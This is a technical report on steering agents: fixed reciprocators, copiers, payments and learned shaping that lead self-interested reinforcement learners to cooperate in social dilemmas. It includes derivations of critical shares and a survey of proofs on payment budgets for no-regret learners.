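# Steering agents that promote cooperation among learning agents

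## Steering agents, learning agents and the games they play

A steering agent is an agent that a designer adds to a population of self-interested learning agents to change which actions benefit them, so that they learn to cooperate. The idea comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its games and much of its theory come from economics and evolutionary biology.

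Steering agents address a problem that arises in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting although all would do better if all cooperated. Agents that learn independently in such games, each trying to increase its own reward, usually learn to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open-source language models this way in three two-player games. The models tended to cooperate at first, but in all three games their average reward fell to the level that greedy play produces. Small neural networks had also learned to defect in experiments since the 1990s.

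Often nobody has the access needed to give every agent a different goal. Piche and colleagues mention crawlers, programs that gather training data for language models, which competed so hard for downloads from small code-hosting sites that they knocked some of the sites offline. The owner of one crawler can usually change only that crawler. A designer in that position can still try to steer the agents by controlling a fraction of them or by using a budget for payments.

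### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning an agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action in each state. Q-learning is a simple and common version. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s,a), for every state s and action a. The entry is its current estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each move it corrects the entry it has just used:

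Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest table entry for s′ over all actions a′. The term in brackets is the difference between the value the agent now has reason to expect and its old table entry. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to the old entry. For example, with α = 0.1, an old entry of 0, a reward of 4 and no future rewards, the new entry is 0.4. The discount factor γ sets the weight of future rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred rounds away still counts for more than a third of its full value, while at γ = 0 the agent ignores future rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random so that it keeps testing the alternatives.

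The method suits an environment that doesn't change, but when other agents are learning too, the environment changes with them. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) give the example of rock-paper-scissors in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. If agent A always plays rock, agent B should learn to play paper. But as A also learns, paper stops being the right answer, even though nothing B observes about the state of the game has changed. An agent's expected return can therefore change while its own policy stays the same, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that the usual guarantees that learning will converge then no longer hold. A naive learner is a learning agent that treats the others as part of a fixed environment.

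A steering agent uses the same weakness to influence a naive learner. The other players are part of the learner's environment, so changing how some of them behave changes which of the learner's actions are rewarded.

### Three games

Most work on steering uses one of three games. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in the form biologists call the donation game. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. A player who defects loses and gives nothing. Two cooperators each end up with b − c, and two defectors each end up with zero. Yet defecting saves a player c whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

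The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group of n players. Each holds some coins and either contributes them to a common pot or keeps them. The pot grows by a multiplication factor f, and all n players share it equally, contributors or not. A player's payoff is

(f/n) × (all coins contributed) + (coins the player kept)

A contributor gets back only f/n of each coin. If f lies between 1 and n, each player loses by contributing, but the group gains. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) uses two players with four coins each and f = 1.5. A player who contributes all four coins gets three back and the other player receives three, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. In a group of ten with the same f, the contributor would get back only 0.6 of a coin.

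In the stag hunt, each player chooses between hunting a stag, which works only if both hunt, and gathering food alone, which is safe. Hunting is cooperation and gathering is defection. The table shows one player's payoff in each game. The prisoner's dilemma has b = 5 and c = 1, and the public goods game is the one just described. The stag hunt payoffs come from *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

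| Moves | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Strictly speaking, the stag hunt is not a social dilemma. The best response to a cooperator is to cooperate (4 rather than 2), and the best response to a defector is to defect (1 rather than 0), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A player who expects the other to hunt (cooperate) with probability p gets 4p from hunting and 2p + (1 − p) from gathering (defecting), so hunting is better once p exceeds one third. Learners can still miss the good outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) explain in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that a little doubt leads one player to choose the safe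 action, which gives the other more reason to doubt. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence that the other player will cooperate doesn't help, because defecting against a certain cooperator still earns one point more.

### Why learners usually defect, and when they do not

Suppose a Q-learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against one-off opponents who cooperate with probability p. Cooperating brings pb − c on average and defecting brings pb, so the learned value of defection settles c above that of cooperation, whatever p is. Geng and colleagues prove that mutual defection is the only outcome of the one-shot game in which each learner's preferred action is also its best reply. They also find that cooperation can linger if the learners start out optimistic and explore too little, but vanishes when they explore more.

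In a repeated game, cooperation can be worthwhile because a partner can respond to earlier moves. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) defines r as how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after a cooperative move than after a defection. Each extra unit of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c and brings back br, so cooperating is worthwhile when r exceeds c/b. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish learners, each adjusting its strategy in whatever direction raised its payoff fastest. The population ended in unconditional defection when all the learners had the same learning rate. When the rates varied widely around the same average, it ended in generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections, because the slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for cooperation to become worthwhile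 again.

There are other exceptions to defection among independent learners. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs that remember the previous round and never stop exploring, and found settings in which they play cooperative strategies most of the time. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that whether two Q-learners cooperate a lot, a little or never depends only on the learning rate and discount factor. Because independent learners have a strong tendency to defect but do not always do so, an experiment on steering needs to measure what its learners do without steering agents.

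### Reputation and stern judging

In a large population, two agents may seldom meet twice, leaving a victim of defection no chance to respond. Reputation lets other agents respond instead. Each agent has a public label, good or bad, and a reputation norm assigns it a new label based on its last action and its partner's label. Two actions and two partner labels make four cases, and each case can earn either label, so there are sixteen possible norms of this kind.

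The norm that matters most here is stern judging. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named it in *Stern-Judging* after it came out ahead in their evolutionary simulations of 64 competing tribes. An agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite in either case. An agent with a bad reputation can therefore regain a good one in any encounter with a single right move.

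The norms that researchers most often compare with stern judging differ from it only in how they judge actions towards bad partners, as *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* and *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) both explain. Under simple standing, an agent earns a good reputation whether it cooperates or defects with a bad partner, while under shunning it earns a bad one either way. Scoring ignores the partner's reputation and judges cooperation as good and defection as bad. An agent that punishes defectors therefore loses its own good reputation under shunning or scoring.

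A reciprocator cooperates with partners who have a good reputation and defects against those with a bad one, whatever its own reputation. Under stern judging, this rule keeps the reciprocator's own reputation good, apart from occasional mistakes in assigning reputations. An unconditional cooperator fares worse because it gets a bad reputation each time it helps a partner who has one.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) calculates the value of a good reputation in a population where everybody follows the reciprocator's rule under a norm such as stern judging. Being good rather than bad is worth exactly one extra benefit b. If observers assign the wrong label with probability μ, cooperating with a good partner raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ, so a player gains by cooperating when (1 − 2μ)b exceeds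 c. For example, if b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.001, then (1 − 2μ)b is 4.99, which exceeds c.

But the calculation assumes that everybody else already discriminates by reputation. If nobody does, a good reputation brings no benefit and defection remains the best reply. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) observe in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* that reputation turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, with a good equilibrium and a bad one. Their ten Q-learners mostly reached the bad one. Even with stern judging in force, cooperation reached only about 40% when the benefit was ten times the cost, and at five times the cost the norm made almost no difference. With the same norm, Orzan and colleagues got the opposite result for Q-learners in their two-player public goods game, where reputation was enough without any steering agents. They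 attribute this to the smaller gap between the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

### Three ways to steer

A designer can supply that help through fixed conduct, through payment or through learned shaping.

Steering by fixed behaviour means adding agents that do not learn. These are usually reciprocators, which help learners with a good reputation and refuse to help those without one, so learners can discover by trial and error that a good reputation is worth keeping. Anastassacos and colleagues used fixed agents to steer Q-learners this way, and Orzan and colleagues call such agents "steering agents". Unconditional cooperators also behave in a fixed way, but they treat defectors and cooperators alike. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they therefore leave the payoff gap of c between cooperating and defecting unchanged. In a stag hunt, they can still help by raising the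 chance that a stag hunter finds a partner.

Payments steer agents by changing their rewards. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) describes steering as influencing agents while they learn, typically by adjusting what they earn, though its own method changes what they observe. If cooperating costs 1, any payment above 1 for each cooperative move makes cooperation the better action in the one-shot game, even for a learner surrounded by defectors. The payment may come from an outsider who does not play or from other players. In the second case, each player uses an incentive function, which is a learned rule for how much reward to give another agent for its actions.

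In learned shaping, the designer trains an agent to account for how its play changes what its co-players learn, rather than specifying its steering behavior in advance. An early method, LOLA, included a model of the opponent's learning in the agent's own update. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

These methods differ from changing every agent's reward. Piche and colleagues describe a variant of their training in which each agent pursues the sum of all players' rewards. In the table's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then adds 5 − 1 = 4 to the total, so every agent prefers to cooperate and no dilemma remains. However, somebody must control the training of the whole population. Under fixed conduct and learned shaping, the learners keep their selfish goal and original payoffs, and only the behaviour around them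 changes. Payment changes what the learners receive, but they still pursue their own reward, and somebody has to fund the payments.

Peysakhovich and Lerer examined an intermediate case, in which the designer changes the reward of a single agent. Their prosocial agent values both its own payoff and its partner's. With equal weights and the stag hunt numbers above, it values hunting at 4 if its partner hunts and 1 if its partner gathers, and it values gathering at 1 either way. It therefore hunts if it assigns any nonzero probability to its partner hunting, which gives a selfish partner good reason to hunt too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change produces an agent that cooperates with everyone, so a selfish partner earns 5 by defecting and only 4 by cooperating.

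### Reading a result on shares

Experiments with fixed steering agents often report how cooperation changes with the share of steering agents, their number divided by the size of the whole population. The interesting quantity is the critical share, above which the learning agents turn to cooperation. A rising curve of average cooperation is poor evidence for one, because steering agents are themselves part of the average. If they make up a share s of the population and cooperate at rate x, while the learners cooperate at rate y, the average is

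average cooperation = s·x + (1 − s)·y

Adding steering agents that always cooperate to a population of learners that never do raises the average cooperation rate from zero to 30% if the steering agents make up 30% of the population, even though no learner has changed its behavior. This rise, which comes only from counting the steering agents' own cooperative moves, is the composition effect. Induced cooperation is cooperation by the learners that would not occur without the steering agents. Measuring it requires comparing y, the learners' cooperation rate, at the given share of steering agents with y at a share of zero.

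With reciprocators, the composition effect is smaller and harder to guess. For example, in a large population under stern judging, 30% of agents might be reciprocators while the other 70% always defect. A defector is judged good whenever its last partner was bad, so in the long run about 41% of defectors are in good standing. Reciprocators help one another and these defectors, so they cooperate in about 59% of their encounters. Average cooperation is therefore nearly 18%, although again no learner ever cooperates.

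Large effects are easier to interpret, since the composition effect can never exceed s. An average of 90% with 20% steering agents means that the learners cooperate at least 87.5% of the time. For smaller effects, it is safer to leave the steering agents out of the average. Evolutionary studies of "zealots", players that always cooperate, have done this for years. Both *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (2012) and *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) report cooperation among ordinary players only. In the 2019 paper's stag hunt, cooperation among ordinary players stays near zero until zealots make up about 15% of the population, then jumps to 100%. An average over the whole population would have shown a gradual rise before the jump, due only to the growing share of zealots.

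Orzan and colleagues, by contrast, average cooperation over steering and learning agents together. In their public goods game with f = 1.5, reputations and noisy information about f, average cooperation was 0.33 without steering agents and 0.41 when they made up 30% of the population. If the steering agents cooperated in about 60% of their rounds, the learners could have stayed at 0.33 and the overall average would still have been 0.41. If the steering agents always cooperated, the learners' average must have dropped to about 0.16.

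## How a minority can make cooperation pay: the calculation

A learner surrounded by defectors gains nothing from a good reputation. If some of the agents it meets are reciprocators, a good reputation brings it some help. The critical share of reciprocators is the share at which that help equals what the learner gives up to earn the reputation. The following calculation is original to this report and assumes a large population that plays the donation game in random pairs under stern judging, with one public label per agent and no mistakes. A share s of the agents are reciprocators, so their labels are always good. The rest are learners, who all defect at the start.

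### A threshold of c/b

Let g be the fraction of learners in good standing. A randomly chosen partner is then good with probability s + (1 − s)g. A defector is good exactly when its last partner was bad, so in the long run

g = 1 − [s + (1 − s)g], which gives g = (1 − s)/(2 − s).

The probability that a random partner is good is 1 − g, or 1/(2 − s).

A defector receives b only when it meets a reciprocator while its own label is good. It therefore earns b·s·g per meeting and pays nothing. Now suppose a single learner switches to the reciprocator's rule. Its label is always good from then on, so every reciprocator it meets helps it, which is worth b·s per meeting. It pays c whenever its partner is good. Its payoff is b·s − c/(2 − s), and switching pays if

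b·s − c/(2 − s) > b·s·g.

Moving b·s·g to the left and c/(2 − s) to the right gives b·s(1 − g) > c/(2 − s). Since 1 − g is 1/(2 − s), the denominators cancel and the condition becomes s > c/b.

So much cancels because the two rules differ only when the partner is good. Against a bad partner, an agent following either rule defects and ends up with a good label. With a good partner, the reciprocator gives up c to get a good label. In the next meeting, that label brings b if the new partner is a reciprocator, which happens with probability s. The learner therefore gives up c for an expected return of b·s. The label lasts for only one meeting because the next judgment overwrites it.

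With b = 5 and c = 1 the threshold is 20%:

| Share of reciprocators | Learners in good standing | Payoff from defecting | Payoff after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| 20% | 44% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.91 |

A learner that switched to helping everybody would do worse than under either rule, with a payoff of −0.12 at a share of 30%.

The formula gives a threshold of 10% when the benefit is ten times the cost and 50% when it is only twice the cost. In a small population, the share of reciprocators can change only in steps. A learner in a population of ten has nine possible partners, so it meets a reciprocator with probability 1/9 (11%) if there is one and 2/9 (22%) if there are two. At b/c = 5 the threshold is 20%, so two reciprocators are needed. By the same calculation, a population of twenty needs four and a population of a hundred needs twenty,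 so the critical share stays at 20%. The simulations by Anastassacos and colleagues also show a jump at that share.

The threshold is also a tipping point, because each learner that switches to reciprocating increases the next learner's incentive to switch. At b/c = 10, one reciprocator in a population of ten is enough, since 1/9 exceeds 1/10. A learner that happened to reciprocate for a while could be that one, which may be why Anastassacos and colleagues' learners sometimes cooperated at that ratio even without steering agents.

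Other models give the same threshold. Chavalarias's *Emergence of cooperation, selection of interactions and network formation* studies a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and a reciprocator copies that move. If the population contains no unconditional cooperators, cooperating first earns more on average than defecting first once the share of reciprocators exceeds p/r. Here r is the payoff of mutual cooperation and p that of mutual defection, on a scale where exploiting a cooperator earns 1 and being exploited earns 0. On that scale, the donation game has r = b/(b + c) and p = c/(b + c), so p/r is again c/b, even though Chavalarias's model has no reputations.

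*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) comes closer to the present setting. Its agents imitate successful others, and defectors and reciprocators balance when the reciprocators' share is c/[b(ε − u)], where u is the chance that an observer assigns the wrong label and ε is the chance that an agent that means to help a good partner ends up with a good label. Without errors, ε − u equals 1 and the balance point is c/b. The balance is unstable, and above it reciprocators take over the whole population.

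### What the threshold leaves out

Two of the omissions are easy to repair. Label errors with probability μ scale the return by 1 − 2μ, as in the calculation by Glynatsi and colleagues. And because the return comes one meeting later, a Q-learner multiplies it by its discount factor γ. The condition becomes

γ(1 − 2μ)s > c/b.

Anastassacos and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and μ = 0.001, which moves the threshold at b/c = 5 from 20% to 20.2%. A population of ten still needs two reciprocators, but a population of a hundred now needs 21.

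The discount factor also sets a limit that adding steering agents cannot overcome. Even if everybody else reciprocates (s = 1), a learner with γ below c/b gains nothing by cooperating. Geng and colleagues derive this limit for Q-learners under the "leading eight", a family of successful combinations of norm and strategy that includes stern judging. Under scoring, they find that reciprocation is stable when γq exceeds c/b, where q is the probability that an agent can see its partner's label. Their q corresponds to s here, since both measure how often a partner responds to the label.

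Exploration by the other learners doesn't shift the threshold. A defector that explores will sometimes cooperate at random, but it does so with good and bad partners alike, so a good label becomes no more valuable. Exploration does make learning noisier. With two reciprocators among ten agents, b = 5 and c = 1, cooperating with a good partner brings an average gain of only 0.11, while single rewards range from −1 to 5, so a learner needs many meetings to detect the gain.

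Exploration can replace steering agents when learners explore differently with good and bad partners. In one of Geng and colleagues' simulations, a hundred learners under scoring moved from universal defection to reciprocation on their own. These agents always defected against partners they saw as bad and had to learn only how to treat good ones. They began by exploring all the time, so at the start they helped partners they saw as good half the time. With b = 5 and labels visible nine times out of ten, a good label was already worth about 5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.25, more than twice the cost of cooperating, so the learners probably started above the threshold.

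A more serious omission is that the learner has to connect its current action with its later reputation. It loses c in one meeting and gains b in another, from a different partner. A Q-table can credit that later reward to the action that earned it if the state includes the learner's own label. Geng and colleagues' learners see both labels. Anastassacos and colleagues define action rules that depend on both labels, but they describe the learners' states as the opponents' reputations. If the state included only the opponent's label, the next state would be the same on average whether the learner had cooperated or defected, so cooperation would stay c behind defection at any share of reciprocators. Since their learners did turn to cooperation, they presumably had access to their own labels in some form.

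The calculation also depends on everyone seeing the same labels. According to *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024), universal defection is the only stable outcome under stern judging when each agent keeps its own private view of the others. A reciprocator that refuses to help someone it considers bad is labeled bad by everyone who considers that partner good, so each disagreement leads to more. The derivation assumes that reciprocators can guarantee one another a good label, which they cannot do when their views differ.

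### Helping everyone and copying the learner

In the public goods game, a contributed coin returns f/n to the player who gave it, whatever the other players do. With five players, one coin each and f = 3, a contributor ends up with 3 coins and a free rider with 3.4 if the other four all contribute. If none of the others contributes, the contributor ends up with 0.6 and the free rider with 1. Contributing loses the player 0.4 coins in both cases, so steering agents that always contribute make the learner richer without giving it any reason to contribute.

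An agent that copies the learner does give it a reason. Suppose m steering agents contribute exactly when the learner does. Each coin from the learner then brings m more coins into the pot, and the learner's return per coin is

f(1 + m)/n.

In the example, this return is 0.6 without copiers and 1.2 with one. Contributing pays when m exceeds n/f − 1. This threshold has the same form as the earlier one. Contributing a coin costs the learner a net 1 − f/n, or 0.4, and each copier's response earns the learner f/n, or 0.6, so the number of copiers has to exceed 0.4/0.6. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) derives an equivalent condition for a player whose neighbours include a given share of copying agents.

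Their condition gives each player copiers that follow only that player. In a group with several learners, one copier cannot match each of them individually, and the requirement becomes much stricter. Suppose the copiers contribute the average of what the L learners contribute, where L = n − m. Each coin a learner contributes then adds only m/L coins from the copiers, and the learner's return on that coin is f/L. Contributing therefore pays only if L is less than f. With n = 5 and f = 3, one copier among four learners raises the return from 0.6 to just 0.75. Two copiers raise it to exactly 1, so contributing does not pay until there are three copiers and two learners.

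Unconditional cooperators can have a conditional effect if agents choose whether to stay with a partner. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analyse learners that shift their probability of cooperating in whatever direction raises their reward. They prove that such learners end in defection under random matching. The result changes under a rule that keeps two partners together only if both have just cooperated. For episodes of two rounds, cooperation grows at first if

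b × (variance of the cooperation probability across the population) > 2c.

The variance matters because a cooperator's advantage comes from keeping a partner who cooperates more than average. If all agents cooperate equally often, a new partner is as good as the old one. Fixed cooperators can supply the variance. When they make up a share s of the agents and all the learners defect, the variance is s(1 − s). At b/c = 12, the condition holds for s between about 21% and 79%. Above the upper limit, cooperators are so common that losing one as a partner makes little difference.

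The variance of a probability is at most one quarter, so in two-round episodes the benefit must exceed eight times the cost. Russell and colleagues write four times, but that doesn't follow from their inequality. Longer episodes relax the requirement. In their model of average behaviour, cooperation rises, but not to the point where everyone always cooperates.

### Tipping points in the stag hunt

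In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 2 and 1, a learner does better by hunting if its chance of meeting a hunter is above one third. Steering agents that always hunt can raise it above that even if every learner gathers. A population of ten needs four of them, because three give a chance of 3/9, which leaves the learner indifferent. The steering agents don't have to respond to how others behave, since hunting is already the best response to a hunter.

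The designer may later be able to withdraw the steering agents that hunt. Once they are gone, the chance of meeting a hunter is the fraction of learners that hunt, and hunting remains the better choice while that fraction exceeds one third. The designer can also withdraw reciprocators under stern judging when more than c/b of the remaining agents reciprocate. Copiers in the public goods game have to stay, because without them the return on a coin falls back to f/n and the learners gain by keeping their coins.

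*Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result for an infinite population. A fixed share of the agents never changes its action, while the others move towards whichever action has the higher payoff. In a stag hunt, all the adaptive agents end up cooperating if the share of committed cooperators is above the tipping point. Committed defectors can prevent this, and with the payoffs above they do so if they make up more than two thirds of the population. In a prisoner's dilemma, the adaptive agents all defect, however many committed cooperators there are.

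The result is less welcome in the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the best reply only while cooperators are scarce. Adaptive agents reduce their own cooperation by as much as the committed cooperators add, so total cooperation stays the same until the committed cooperators alone exceed the level at which the population would have settled without them.

Random fluctuations can still carry the population in a stag hunt across the tipping point from below. Huang and colleagues find that the average wait for this falls exponentially as the barrier shrinks. With the payoffs used here, their formula makes the logarithm of the wait a constant plus a term proportional to (1/3 − s)², where s is the share of steering agents. Steering agents at half the critical share cut this term by three quarters, so a group too small to force the change can still make it happen much sooner.

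Sampling noise could also undo cooperation after the steering agents have left. Geng and colleagues estimate how quickly noise drives learners out of defection and out of cooperation, for Q-learners that train against themselves and average B encounters in each update. For the same payoffs, the rate of escape from defection falls with B roughly as exp(−B/16α), where α is the learning rate, and the rate of escape from cooperation as exp(−4B/α), which is far smaller. They show that defection is easier to leave than cooperation whenever hunting is the better choice against a partner that hunts half the time. In such a game, noise poses little threat to cooperation once the learners have reached it.

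### Critical shares when agents imitate

Many published critical shares come from models in which agents copy one another instead of learning from their own rewards, and copying can lower that share considerably. Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking co-existence*, analyse a game in which two players each earn a if they choose the same action and 1 − a if they don't. When a is above one half, this is a coordination game, and an agent guided by its own rewards should switch only when more than half the population plays the other action.

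In their model, an agent picks another at random and adopts its action at a rate proportional to what that action earns. Some agents therefore copy zealots even while the zealots earn less than the majority, and zealots never copy anyone back. The critical share of zealots simplifies to

(√(2a) − 1)/(√(2a) + 1).

For a above one half, the critical share is 14.6% at a = 0.9 and never exceeds 17.2%, about a third of what reward-guided learners would need. Calculations for a population of only 100 agree closely with the formula. When a is below one half, different actions yield higher payoffs than matching ones, and the zealots have to overcome that advantage. The critical share is then (1 − 2a)/(1 − a), which is one third at a = 0.4 and 89% at a = 0.1.

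The critical number of zealots also depends on how strongly imitators respond to payoffs. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* includes a stag hunt whose tipping point without zealots is one half. In that game, the critical number is about 0.4 zealots per ordinary agent (29% of the whole population) when the response is fairly strong, but only 0.08 (7%) when it is weak. Under another common imitation rule, in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs, there is a critical mass of 0.3 zealots per ordinary agent even in the prisoner's dilemma.

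This explains why some studies favour unconditional helpers. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) models people who play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma alongside AI agents and imitate one another. AI agents that help everyone produce more cooperation than agents that help only cooperators when imitation depends weakly on payoffs, but less when it depends strongly on them. A review by Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, likewise concludes that the advantage of unconditional cooperators depends on how others adapt. Q-learners don't imitate, so unconditional cooperators can't get them to cooperate by setting an example.

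## What has been proved about steering learners with payments

A payer outside the game can change every learner's incentives at once by adding to their rewards, whereas reciprocators and copiers change a learner's incentives only when there are enough of them. The payer needs a budget, and most of the proofs concern how small that budget can be.

### The steering problem

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual version of the problem. Learners play the same game for T rounds. In each round the payer chooses a rule for payments, which may depend on everyone's actions but can never be negative. As T grows, the payer wants the learners to play a target equilibrium of the original game in nearly all rounds, and wants the average payment per round to shrink to zero.

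The only assumption about the learners is that they are no-regret, meaning that their regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the others do. A learner's regret is how much more it would have gained by playing the single best action in every round, with everyone else's moves and the payment rules unchanged. Common algorithms keep total regret to roughly √T after T rounds, which is 100 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. A Q-learner that never stops exploring doesn't meet the assumption, because its random moves keep lowering its payoff, and for such a learner the bounds below level off above zero.

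### Payments in two small games

In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, a payment of 1.1 for each cooperative move exceeds the cost of cooperating. The payer then spends 2.2 per round on the two players for as long as it wants them to cooperate. No payment rule can sustain mutual cooperation for less than 2 per round, because either player could earn 5 instead of 4 by defecting and so must receive at least 1 to keep cooperating. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a similar example in which a cooperator receives 2 if its partner defects and 1 if its partner cooperates. Once both cooperate, the payer must still pay each player 1 every round.

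Steering is much cheaper in the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 2 and 1. Suppose the payer promises 1.5 to anyone who hunts while the partner gathers. Hunting now earns 1.5 against a gatherer, compared with 1 for gathering, and it already earned 4 against a hunter, compared with 2. Hunting is therefore better whatever the partner does, even if everybody gathers at the start, and the payer owes nothing when both players hunt.

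The payer still spends something while the players learn. A learner loses at least 0.5 points each time it gathers instead of hunting, so a learner with a total regret of at most 100 points gathers in at most 200 rounds. In each of those rounds, the payer pays its partner at most 1.5. Over 10,000 rounds, the payer therefore spends at most 300 on each player, an average of at most 0.03 per round.

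### How small the payments can be

Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove a general version of the stag hunt result for one-shot games in which the target gives each player one definite action. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a player who follows the target receives a small bonus α, plus a compensation of 1 if anyone else departs from it. The compensation covers any loss those departures could cause the player. The bonus breaks ties in equilibria where another action would earn the player just as much.

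A larger bonus α discourages departures from the target but increases the payments. A learner loses at least α by departing, so the share of rounds with a departure is at most about the average regret divided by α. The average payment is at most about α plus that share, and this sum is smallest when α is near the square root of the average regret. If total regret grows as √T, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4). For two players with a total regret of √T each, the bound on the average payment falls slowly, from 0.57 after ten thousand rounds to 0.057 after a hundred million. The stag hunt did better because hunting needed no bonus.

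Although the average payment can shrink towards zero, Zhang, Farina and colleagues also show that no fixed total budget is enough to steer every no-regret learner. Their proof uses a game with a good and a bad equilibrium. After an initial phase, the learners play the bad equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the current payment rule. Otherwise, they play actions that make the payer spend more than half a point. A payer with budget B can afford this at most 2B times, after which the learners stay in the bad equilibrium, and their regret remains within the permitted bound. But these learners are a worst case. A learner that shifts gradually towards whatever earns more could be past the stag hunt's tipping point when the budget runs out, and would then keep hunting stag.

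In a one-shot game it makes little difference whether the payer sees the players' strategies or only their moves. In a game with several successive moves, the payer may see only the moves the players made, not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no constant cap on the payment per round is then enough for all games. Their counterexample is a stag hunt with n players in which a random draw often selects a single player to choose alone. If everybody gathers, the payer can reward hunting at low cost only at a point that play seldom reaches, because a reward anywhere else would also have to be paid once everybody hunts. The reward at that point has to exceed n/2, which with a hundred players is more than 50 times the highest payoff in the game.

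Steering becomes possible again if the cap on payments can grow with the number of rounds, T. The payer gives everyone a small bonus when all follow the target, and gives a large payment to those who follow it when someone else doesn't. If the learners' regret grows as √T, the large payment grows as T^(1/8), but it is made so rarely that the average payment still shrinks as T^(−1/8). Halving that bound takes 256 times as many rounds. In most of the games that Zhang, Farina and colleagues simulated, a constant cap of 8 or less was enough, so the worst case may be uncommon.

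Some targets also require players to randomise. The paper gives an example in which vanishing payments alone cannot achieve this and the payer must also send the players recommendations.

### When the payer does not know what the learners want

The payment rule for the stag hunt required the payer to know the payoffs. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show how a payer can discover them. With a single learner, the payer starts by paying the same for every action, then keeps lowering the payment for the actions the learner plays most, relative to the others. The average payments eventually cancel the differences between the learner's own payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the partner's move held fixed, the average payment for cooperating would end up 1 higher than that for defecting, so the payer would learn the cost c.

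With several learners, the payer measures one at a time and pays the others to keep their actions fixed. This scales badly because the number of rounds must grow at least about as fast as the number of possible combinations of actions, which exceeds a million for twenty players with two actions each.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also drop the requirement that payments vanish. Their payer maximises the value it gets from the players' behaviour minus what it pays. They prove that the payer's average result can approach the best value available under a correlated equilibrium with payments, in which each player receives recommendations and payments and none gains by disobeying the recommendations. No payer can guarantee more against no-regret learners. This formulation fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the original. A payer that values only mutual cooperation should pay for it when it is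 worth more than 2 per round.

*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) proves that steering players to a target outside the game's equilibria can require constant payments per round, even if the payer also controls what information the players receive. In this game, players choose whether to invest under uncertainty, but the payments are needed for the same reason as in the prisoner's dilemma.

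The newest result on steering learners to an equilibrium drops most of the remaining assumptions that favoured the payer. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) shows that in a game with successive moves, a payer can find its preferred equilibrium and steer the learners to it without knowing their payoffs, while seeing only one realised outcome per round. The average payments shrink roughly as T^(−1/8) over T rounds. This answers a question that Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open. However, the result places a stricter condition on the learners. The payer labels each round with a context, and each learner must learn separately within every context and have no regret in any of them. An ordinary learner that carries over what it learned from one context to the next would not meet this condition.

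### Learners with an unknown update rule

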